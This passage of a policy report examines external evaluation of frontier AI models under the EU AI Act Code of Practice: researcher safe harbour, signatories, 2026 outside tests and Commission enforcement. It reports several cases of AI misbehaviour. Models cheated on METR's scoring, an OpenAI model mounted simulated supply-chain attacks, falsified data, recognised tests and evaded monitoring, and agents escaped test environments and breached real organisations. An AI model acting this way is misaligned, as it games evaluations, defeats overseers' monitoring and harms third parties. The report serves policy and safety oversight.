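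The third condition is harder to apply. A researcher testing whether a model will write working instructions for a nerve agent produces something dangerous if the test succeeds. The sensible reading is that the condition forbids only using or spreading the instructions, since otherwise nobody could safely test for the most serious risks. But a cautious university lawyer might want the provider to confirm this in writing first.

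Under the fifth condition, the provider writes the procedure but may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. That is 42 calendar days if there are no public holidays, compared with 60 days in the second draft and the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives software companies to fix a problem.

The Code allows a longer delay if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception makes sense for a prompt that gets past all of a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, since anybody could copy it from the paper. But the most serious findings are the most likely to fall under the exception, and the Code sets no limit on the delay. A provider could often protect the public just as well by letting the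 researcher publish the conclusion on time without the prompt.

### Researchers whom the provider has not chosen

The provider must publish "suitable criteria" for assessing applications, but it writes the criteria and chooses the researchers itself. It could exclude a persistent critic by requiring, say, ten years of experience or a university post. Longpre and colleagues had wanted independent bodies involved for this reason.

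The EU had already used that approach in the Digital Services Act. A researcher who wants internal data from a very large platform applies to a national regulator, which checks the applicant's independence and data security and decides whether the platform must provide the data. The Code could have given the AI Office a similar role, although the Office's small safety unit would have struggled to handle many applications.

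It is also unclear whether the safe harbour covers people who never went through a provider's selection process. For example, a doctoral student with an ordinary paid account might discover that a model will plan an attack on a water plant if she writes her request as a poem. Even if she reports this and waits six weeks before publishing, the provider might close her account for breaking its terms of service.

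On a narrow reading, she has no protection. The ban on retaliation comes just after the rules on selection and refers to "the independent external evaluators", which suggests the ones the provider has selected. The third condition also refers to "their access", which suggests access the provider has granted. On a broader reading, she is an independent external evaluator because she is qualified and does not depend on the provider, even if the provider did not select her. The recital on interpreting the chapter in light of its purpose supports this reading to some extent, since her discovery helps assess a systemic risk.

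The narrow reading fits the words better. If it is right, the final text protects those who need protection least, because a company is unlikely to sue or suspend somebody it has invited. Longpre and colleagues proposed their safe harbour mainly for people like the student. A signatory could remove the doubt, with little added burden, by extending its promise to everyone who meets the five conditions.

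Even a selected researcher is protected only by the signatory's commitment, which does not bind prosecutors or other companies. Measure 3.5 provides no appeal against a suspension and does not require the signatory to explain it. If the researcher and the signatory disagree about whether a test broke a condition, the signatory decides first, and the researcher can only complain to the AI Office or go to court. Partnership on AI asked for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions of the Code, along with more detailed guidance on external evaluation before and after release.

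A researcher's claim to access also depends on the subject of the research, because Measure 3.5 covers only the systemic risks a provider has identified. Someone who studies whether a model leaks personal data or gives worse medical advice to women may have no claim. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect research on privacy and trustworthiness as well.

Researchers still gained substantially from the Code. Before it, a company could refuse access to a helpful-only version without giving a reason and could try to delay a publication for as long as it liked. A signatory must now offer such access to someone and must normally accept publication within six weeks.

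### Models without a duty of access

A signatory does not have to give researchers this access for a particular risk if its model counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk. The same comparison with an earlier model can therefore exempt a new one from outside testing for that risk both before and after release.

The exemption is harder to justify after release than before it, when it saves the provider from repeating expensive tests. Once the model is released, outside research is one of the main ways to discover that the comparison behind the exemption was wrong, but the exemption may leave researchers with only an ordinary customer account.

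Researchers might study the earlier model instead, but this does not always work. For example, a provider could release a model in March 2026 and compare it with one from May 2025. The newer model would be exempt, and the AI Act gives the provider until August 2027 to bring the older one into compliance, so researchers might have no claim to special access to either for more than a year.

The drafters could have limited the exemption to the helpful-only version, which carries the greatest security risk. To give researchers free access to the version already on sale, a provider only has to supply the computing power for their queries.

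### Researcher programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code, already had programmes that gave selected researchers free API credits. Such credits meet only part of Measure 3.5, because they usually give researchers access to the same model versions, with the same safeguards, that customers get. To meet the rest, a provider also has to offer access to the model's hidden reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and commit to the rules on test data, retaliation and publication.

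A provider that runs a generous bug bounty programme could still be required to give researchers access. The Code lists bug bounties separately from researcher access, as one of eleven examples of monitoring methods, alongside user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and public leaderboards.

A well-designed programme would probably have two levels of access. For the version on sale, the provider could accept almost anyone with a serious research plan and a way of reporting flaws. For the helpful-only version, it could ask researchers for secure computers, background checks and experience with the risk they want to study. Smaller providers can ask the AI Office for support or resources.

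Providers must publish their selection criteria, so researchers can check whether they have met this requirement without seeing a Model Report. It is harder to check whether the selection is fair, because Measure 3.5 does not require providers to publish how many people applied, how many they accepted or how long applicants waited.

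## August 2025 to mid-2026: what signatories did

Signatories accepted external evaluation as the default, and outsiders tested several of the most capable models of 2026. The published tests are mostly of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and cover cyberattacks and loss of control far more than weapons or manipulation. Because Model Reports go only to the AI Office, the public can't tell which of these tests, if any, a provider arranged to comply with the Code.

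### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21. Six are large American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha are the best-known European developers. The other 13 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo.

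Most of these companies probably have no model with systemic risk. The European Commission lets providers choose whether to sign the safety chapter if they have no such model and no plans for one. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to how many companies have to arrange external evaluations.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July. It must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but it has made the same commitment on external evaluation as OpenAI and Google.

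Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. According to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, while the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. In his August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos predicted that Meta would look for convenient readings of the law. He said Meta had added a notice to a model's download page telling people not to deploy the model in the EU, and he expected the AI Office to reject this as a way of complying.

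A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to evaluate its models under Article 55, but it hasn't promised to use external evaluators by default. It can argue that Recital 114 allows it to rely on its own staff. If it publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without permission, but by then the company can't recall it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two such models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the weights are secret, outsiders can normally test the model only through a customer account, unless the company gives them more access.

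The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. It would be a good place to settle questions the drafters left open, such as whether a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent.

### What a safety framework promises

A signatory's Safety and Security Framework need only give a "high-level description" of how the company assesses risks. The company could therefore cover external evaluation in one sentence, whether by promising to have outsiders test every model, copying the Code's exceptions, or merely saying that it may consult outsiders.

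METR's template for a hypothetical developer shows how easily the duty can become vague. In the summary of the August 2025 version, independent external assessment "may inform decisions". This wording is about how much influence an assessment has, but a company could read it as making the assessment itself optional. The summary of the November version requires the developer to give external evaluators access for each identified risk "unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer", which is one of the Code's exceptions. However, this requirement applies to monitoring after release, and the summary doesn't mention external evaluators anywhere else. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code.

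Vague wording in a signatory's own framework doesn't release it from external evaluation, because it has also committed to the Code. Meta didn't sign the Code, so its only promise would be one in its own framework, which it could rewrite. Campos said that Anthropic rewrote its framework ten days before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, removing insider threats from a security standard. Anthropic said its view of the risk had changed. Campos suspected that the company had also found the standard too hard to meet, but he preferred an open change to a broken promise.

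### Outside tests of the main 2026 models

AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which had tested models before the Code existed, did much of the published outside testing in 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Among security companies, Gray Swan tests whether attackers can hijack a model, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on that model's hacking ability.

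A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the published summaries.

| Model | Tester | Subject | Access | Time and timing | Separate report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | AISI | Cyber offence | – | – | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | AISI | Cyber offence | – | – | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | METR | Autonomy, automated AI research | Final version, "railfree" version, raw reasoning | Length not given; report published on the day of the limited release | Yes, after review by OpenAI |
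| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | AISI | Cyber offence | Live internet, cyber filters off | After the limited release | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | AISI | Loss of control, ease of monitoring | Raw reasoning | "Limited" time, before release | Yes, 25 days after release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Apollo | Deception, sabotage | Near-final version; visible reasoning for two days | Three days, before release | Results in OpenAI's system card |
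| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Gray Swan | Hijacking by hidden instructions | Version with safeguards | – | Results in OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Irregular | Cyber offence | – | – | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | METR | Autonomy | – | Report dated on launch day | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 (not signatories) | AISI | Cyber offence | Public weights | After release | Yes |

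Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI are missing from the table. METR's list of evaluation reports includes only models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, although xAI has given METR access. AISI announced closer cooperation with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes evaluating high-risk capabilities, but no title on AISI's blog names a model from either company. These five companies may have used external evaluators who published nothing, which the Code allows.

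The table also contains no test of weapons or harmful manipulation, two of the four risks that every signatory must assess. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that outsiders helped to write but OpenAI ran. This arrangement resembles Microsoft's proposal during the drafting to let outsiders contribute to a provider's own tests. One of OpenAI's tests uses 322 questions from the research organisation SecureBio about virology experiments. Astra got 55.8% of them right, while 36 human virologists had averaged 22.1%.

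Another of these tests shows why access to a helpful-only version matters. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in publications, and OpenAI set a warning level of 80%. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 54, or 90%. The model's true score could therefore be well below the warning level or well above it, depending on how it would have answered the 16 questions it refused. OpenAI used the higher figure as a precaution. Testing a version that didn't refuse could have shown whether the model was above the warning level.

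### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had some of the deeper access that the Code describes, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. It measured the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate.

The result depended on how METR treated cheating. Sol exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the answer.

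| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

These estimates from METR's own test differed by a factor of more than 20, and METR didn't consider any of them robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached the level that OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so its main conclusion depended a lot on the provider's evidence. AISI has had similar problems with its tests, reporting in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability.

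METR also disclosed limits on its independence. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

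The Code requires that providers not control evaluators' conclusions. An agreement like this one may satisfy that rule, because it restricts what METR publishes, not what it concludes. But an evaluator who expects a veto might still write more cautiously. A signatory could avoid this problem by agreeing in writing that it may remove secrets but not conclusions, and that the evaluator may send the full text to the AI Office.

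METR noticed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report such obvious faults, it would probably also notice worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released a model that misbehaved much less. METR had said that it might worry more about such a model than about Sol, because the model might have learned to escape detection.

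### GPT-6 Astra: internal and external tests disagree

OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In one test, OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and hid an easier but off-limits target in the surrounding test system. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

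AISI examined a similar question and got a less reassuring result. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra did, so it couldn't reach a real system. AISI then checked whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack on outsiders by tampering with software they rely on.

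Astra sometimes made useful contributions to open-source projects outside the exercise to win their developers' trust, using invented identities, and wrote malicious code for those projects. This happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The small change in wording made a large difference, but at the lower rate a company that ran 1,000 such tasks could still expect about four attacks.

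On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra attacked systems outside its task more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra therefore looked safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's test but more dangerous than earlier models in AISI's. This is better evidence for external evaluation than Apollo's 2024 finding on o1, because OpenAI and AISI studied the same behaviour. The comparison still isn't controlled, since OpenAI planted two specific targets while AISI simulated the open internet. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

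The case also shows the value of a separate report. OpenAI included AISI's main findings in its system card on release day, which many companies would have been reluctant to do. But the card's section on this test gave no rates for earlier models, so readers couldn't tell from it that Astra had done worse than those models.

Apollo's results were closer to OpenAI's. In one of six test environments, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The Code suggests 20 business days for most tests, and Apollo had only three days, but automation let it run the model thousands of times. With 100 runs, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing Astra falsify data even once.

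More runs could not have settled how to interpret Apollo's results, because at the highest reasoning setting Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it was or might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

AISI also tested abilities that could help a model hide what it is doing:

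- Without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematical problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.
- When told to shape its written reasoning in a certain way, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.
- In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that users normally get were missing.

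AISI didn't have time to test whether Astra evades monitoring when it acts over many steps. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra could sometimes do so, at least when told to.

Together these results look like the case METR had described in June. Astra misbehaved less in most tests and was better able to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI's explanation, that it had trained the model better, may well be right, but a test before release can't easily distinguish a model that has improved from one that has learned to behave well when watched. METR thought telling them apart would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which goes beyond such a test. The Code's requirement for external evaluators would not settle the question even if every provider followed it fully.

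### Hacking ability

Cyber offence has the most published results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's set of 95 short tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. In a simulated break-in to a company network, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts. Only one other model had completed the attack before. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be between about 3% and 56%, but even 3% would matter to a company under constant attack.

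Irregular tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra did much better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard tasks, but neither model solved a task in the top category, "Elite". These results are broadly consistent with OpenAI's classification of Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability, although Irregular and OpenAI use different scales.

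Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from earlier competitions to test whether instructions hidden in a website or document could make Astra harm its own user. An attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 27% for Sol.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic also let METR review its arguments about risk. Because this was a review of evidence rather than an external evaluation, it wouldn't satisfy Appendix 3.5 by itself, but it led to the clearest public disagreement with a provider.

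In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised version received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

In May, METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This doesn't show that the risk was high, but the AI Office would want to know about the criticism because a signatory's Model Report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the criticism came too late to influence the launch.

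METR's *Featured Research* lists more work of this kind, including an attempt in March to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring and a *Frontier Risk Report* in May. This work covers how companies use models internally, which a test of a finished product can miss.

### Did outside findings change a release?

No published result is known to have stopped or delayed one of these models. The nearest case is GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the American government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch and, at the government's request, first released the models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI doesn't attribute the request to an external evaluator's finding. METR's report, published the same day, recommended no restriction.

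OpenAI wrote that it then put the models through its most extensive evaluation period yet before making them generally available. The government's request may therefore have allowed time for more testing.

Outsiders probably had more effect on safeguards than on launch dates. OpenAI wrote that internal and external testers had looked for prompts that bypassed Astra's safeguards, and that it had fixed the problems they found. It didn't say how many of those problems outsiders had found. OpenAI released Astra despite AISI's findings on supply-chain attacks and monitoring, arguing that Astra respected restrictions better than Sol overall and that the release had additional monitoring.

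A company could also have postponed a launch after an outside warning without announcing it. A signatory must state in its Model Report whether and how external evaluators influenced its decision, so the AI Office may know of cases that the public doesn't.

### Were the exceptions used?

No provider appears to have said publicly that it relied on either exception for a 2026 model. This is weak evidence that none did, because the Code doesn't require providers to announce it.

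The most likely candidates are the less capable models in a family. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol together with two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, but METR's report covers only Sol. In September, OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card. OpenAI could properly have exempted these models if they were no riskier than one that had already been through the Code's full process. Outsiders may also have tested them without publishing anything.

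The exception for similarly safe models could hardly have covered Astra's cyber risk, since OpenAI called the model a significant step up. External evaluators would therefore have been the default for that risk, and the tests by AISI and Irregular might have met the requirement. However, METR's post on Sol doesn't mention the Code, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had used outside testers long before it existed. Whether a test satisfied Appendix 3.5 depends on why the provider chose the evaluator, what access it gave for each risk, and whether the evaluator had enough time. System cards include some of this information for some tests, but only a Model Report has to include all of it.

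### Independent assessments of compliance

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' published test methods with Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which covers how hard evaluators must work to bring out a model's abilities. It looked for techniques such as giving the model tools, allowing many attempts, or using a helpful-only version.

It found several of these techniques in what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry is "Not Mentioned". Of these five, only xAI has signed the safety chapter, but its entry concerns Grok-4, which xAI released before the duties began to apply and doesn't have to bring into compliance until August 2027.

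The comparison measures what companies disclosed, so a company that tested well and published nothing would look the same as one that didn't test. It also doesn't cover who ran the tests, so a company could do well on Appendix 3.2 without involving any external evaluators.

In August 2025, Campos predicted that signatories would be fulfilling at least 75% of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. He called this a rough guess, and too little information is public to check it. He also complained that companies sometimes released models well before their system cards, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra on the day it released the models, as Campos wanted companies to do, though it may have had reasons other than the Code.

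## Since July 2026: enforcement powers and incidents during model testing

For the first year of the duties, the AI Office could ask a provider how outsiders had tested its model but could not punish one that refused to answer. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. They therefore cover Meta and the Chinese developers that did not sign the Code.

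Until then, the Commission's access to models had depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI gave it access to a new model earlier in 2026, but it still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Pisonero Hernández reported in the news service Agence Europe that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. She also quoted Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that access would become mandatory from August where necessary.

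### How the powers work

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can begin by asking a provider in writing for the documents the provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may talk to the provider first.

The European Commission's *Article 92* covers evaluations of the model itself. The AI Office must first consult the board of member-state representatives, and it may evaluate a model only to check compliance when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It does not have to send a written request before an evaluation to investigate systemic risks.

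The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and came into force eight days after the powers began to apply. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. This access can include source code, weights, the computers that run the model, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This is deeper access than any external evaluator is known to have had to a leading closed model.

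Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act, giving incomplete or misleading information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order to correct a problem. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

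Breaking the Code is not on this list. A signatory that skips an external evaluation without a valid exception has broken a voluntary commitment, but the Commission would still have to show that the signatory had also broken the Act, for instance because its own tests fell short of the state of the art. However, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory that keeps them may receive a smaller one.

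The Implementing Regulation also contains the closest thing to a veto over a release. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence points to one at first sight.

Providers had feared a "de facto pre-approval regime" during the drafting, and this power will not reassure them. It differs from pre-approval because a company may release its model unless the Commission intervenes. A provider might challenge the power in court. The Regulation cites as its legal basis two paragraphs of the Act that mention arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, but not emergency bans.

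### Can the Commission replace a missing external evaluation?

Suppose a provider wrongly claims that its new model is similarly safe for cyber offence and releases it without an external evaluation. Under the Code, the full Model Report may arrive 15 business days after launch. If the AI Office then gives the provider 20 business days to answer questions, takes 15 to study the answers, consult the board and order access, and tests the model for 20, it would have results 70 business days, or 14 weeks, after launch. The 15 days for the report and the 20 for testing come from the Code, and the other two figures are assumptions. The AI Office would find it hard to move much faster on this ground.

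Article 92 does not specify whether the Commission can evaluate models "before release", although a summary of Stan's article claims that the Commission can. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office may hear of a model early. But it normally sees the provider's reasons for skipping an external evaluation only at launch, so it is unlikely to intervene earlier unless something else has alarmed it.

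Staff numbers also limit how many models the AI Office can evaluate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. If a team of five needs 40 working days for each of the four compulsory risks, one model takes 800 person-days. Thirty-six people work about 7,900 person-days a year, so they could evaluate about ten models a year if they did nothing else. They also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and answer providers' questions.

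The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can choose them from a standing list after a public call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement. A provider can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

The Commission may have difficulty finding experts who are both independent and experienced. In judging independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the most experienced evaluators have recently tested models for providers. Even METR, which takes no payment, signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. If the Commission applies the criteria strictly, it may have to rely on academics who have never had deep access to a leading model.

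| | External evaluation under Appendix 3.5 | Commission evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before release, by default | When the AI Office has grounds, probably after release |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The provider | The Commission |
| Access | What the provider considers necessary for the risk | What the Commission orders, up to the level of the provider's employees |
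| If the provider refuses | It has to justify this in its Model Report | It risks a fine |

The Commission's power is therefore useful for checking a doubtful claim or an especially worrying model, and the possibility of a check gives providers a reason to be honest in their Model Reports. But these checks cannot replace routine testing before release. An evaluation that finishes 14 weeks after launch cannot prevent harm the model has already caused, and if the provider has published the weights, it is too late to withdraw the model.

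### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, but only the mildest of them, the request for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August.

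Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late, since the news was already out by then. It describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies, so probably fewer had to answer questions about external evaluation. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

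Beyond whether a provider had used external evaluators, the AI Office asked what access they had received and what the provider had done about their safety recommendations, according to the compliance firm Nemko Digital. These are sensible questions, because a provider can meet the letter of Appendix 3.5 while giving the evaluator little access or ignoring the results of a good test. The public still can't tell from system cards how often either happens.

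Although the AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information", Article 91 requires a provider of a general-purpose model to supply the information, and a provider that doesn't risks a fine.

In October, Virkkunen said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not identify, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa. She also said there was a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough.

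### Is external testing already an obligation?

In November, Virkkunen went further, telling journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges a provider with a very capable model to have outside experts test it (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Article 55 contains no such requirement, and Recital 114 mentions internal and external testing as alternatives. If she was stating the Commission's considered position, the Commission has adopted the stricter reading of the recital that supporters of compulsory testing proposed in early 2025.

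She may only have been simplifying. External evaluation is the default for signatories under the Code, and a politician talking to reporters might well call that an obligation under the Act and leave out the exceptions. Treating one interview remark as a legal interpretation would be unwise, especially since the Commission's guidelines do not contain that interpretation.

The difference matters most for companies outside the Code. If Meta tests a model only with its own staff, the Commission could argue that this no longer reflects the "state of the art" that Article 55 requires, because leading competitors regularly use outside testers. This argument has become stronger since 2025, as more companies have published outside tests, but it is still weaker for weapons and manipulation, where such tests are rare. Only the Court of Justice could settle the matter, if a case came before it.

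### The follow-up questions

The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, this time about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told the journalists that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

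According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor. AISI had reported evidence of this for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Commission may have had other reports in mind, but its question shows how an outside finding can be useful to a regulator even when it doesn't stop a release.

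As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation or a fine for a provider. This is consistent with *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, in which the Commission called technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and said it might use its formal powers if discussions were not sufficient.

Some campaigners wanted faster enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In November, The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by Stuart Russell and others, wrote to EU leaders asking for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they argued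 that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify providers' claims, for example about test results.

They are right about the exception for similarly safe models, which depends almost entirely on benchmark scores that the provider produces. The AI Office could check a provider's claim to this exception by rerunning the same benchmarks on both models, which would take far less than 20 business days, and do a full evaluation only if its scores differed from the provider's. The Office has at least begun to add expertise. Mätzler reports that it appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models.

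### Rules for evaluators

The AI Office has also started to work out who is independent and qualified enough to evaluate a model for a provider, which Appendix 3.5 leaves open. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop planned for 15 July. The Office wanted people with experience of high-quality evaluations, such as uplift studies or white-box tests, or a record of influential work on the subject. It said the workshop would inform "robust requirements" for external evaluators under the Code.

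No revised text of Appendix 3.5 appears to have come out by early December. The chairs had suggested reviewing the chapter every two years, which would mean July 2027. But the AI Office can change a lot without revising the text. For example, if it explains when a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent, every signatory will know whether it can keep using the firm it hired last year.

The AI Office said that the workshop would not cover experts the Commission appoints, but it could still borrow from the rules for them. The factors in the Implementing Regulation, including recent contracts, are much more specific than the Code's ban on financial, operational and managerial dependence. But they could hardly work if applied strictly to external evaluators, because a provider that pays an evaluator always has a contract with it. A workable rule might limit the share of an evaluator's income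 that can come from one provider and require the evaluator to disclose the rest.

### Incidents during tests

While the AI Office was discussing who should test models, several tests went wrong. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

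At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A Meta model also broke into another company's systems during a test, and Meta attributed the breach to its testing partner, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

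At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended external cyber evaluations. It had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

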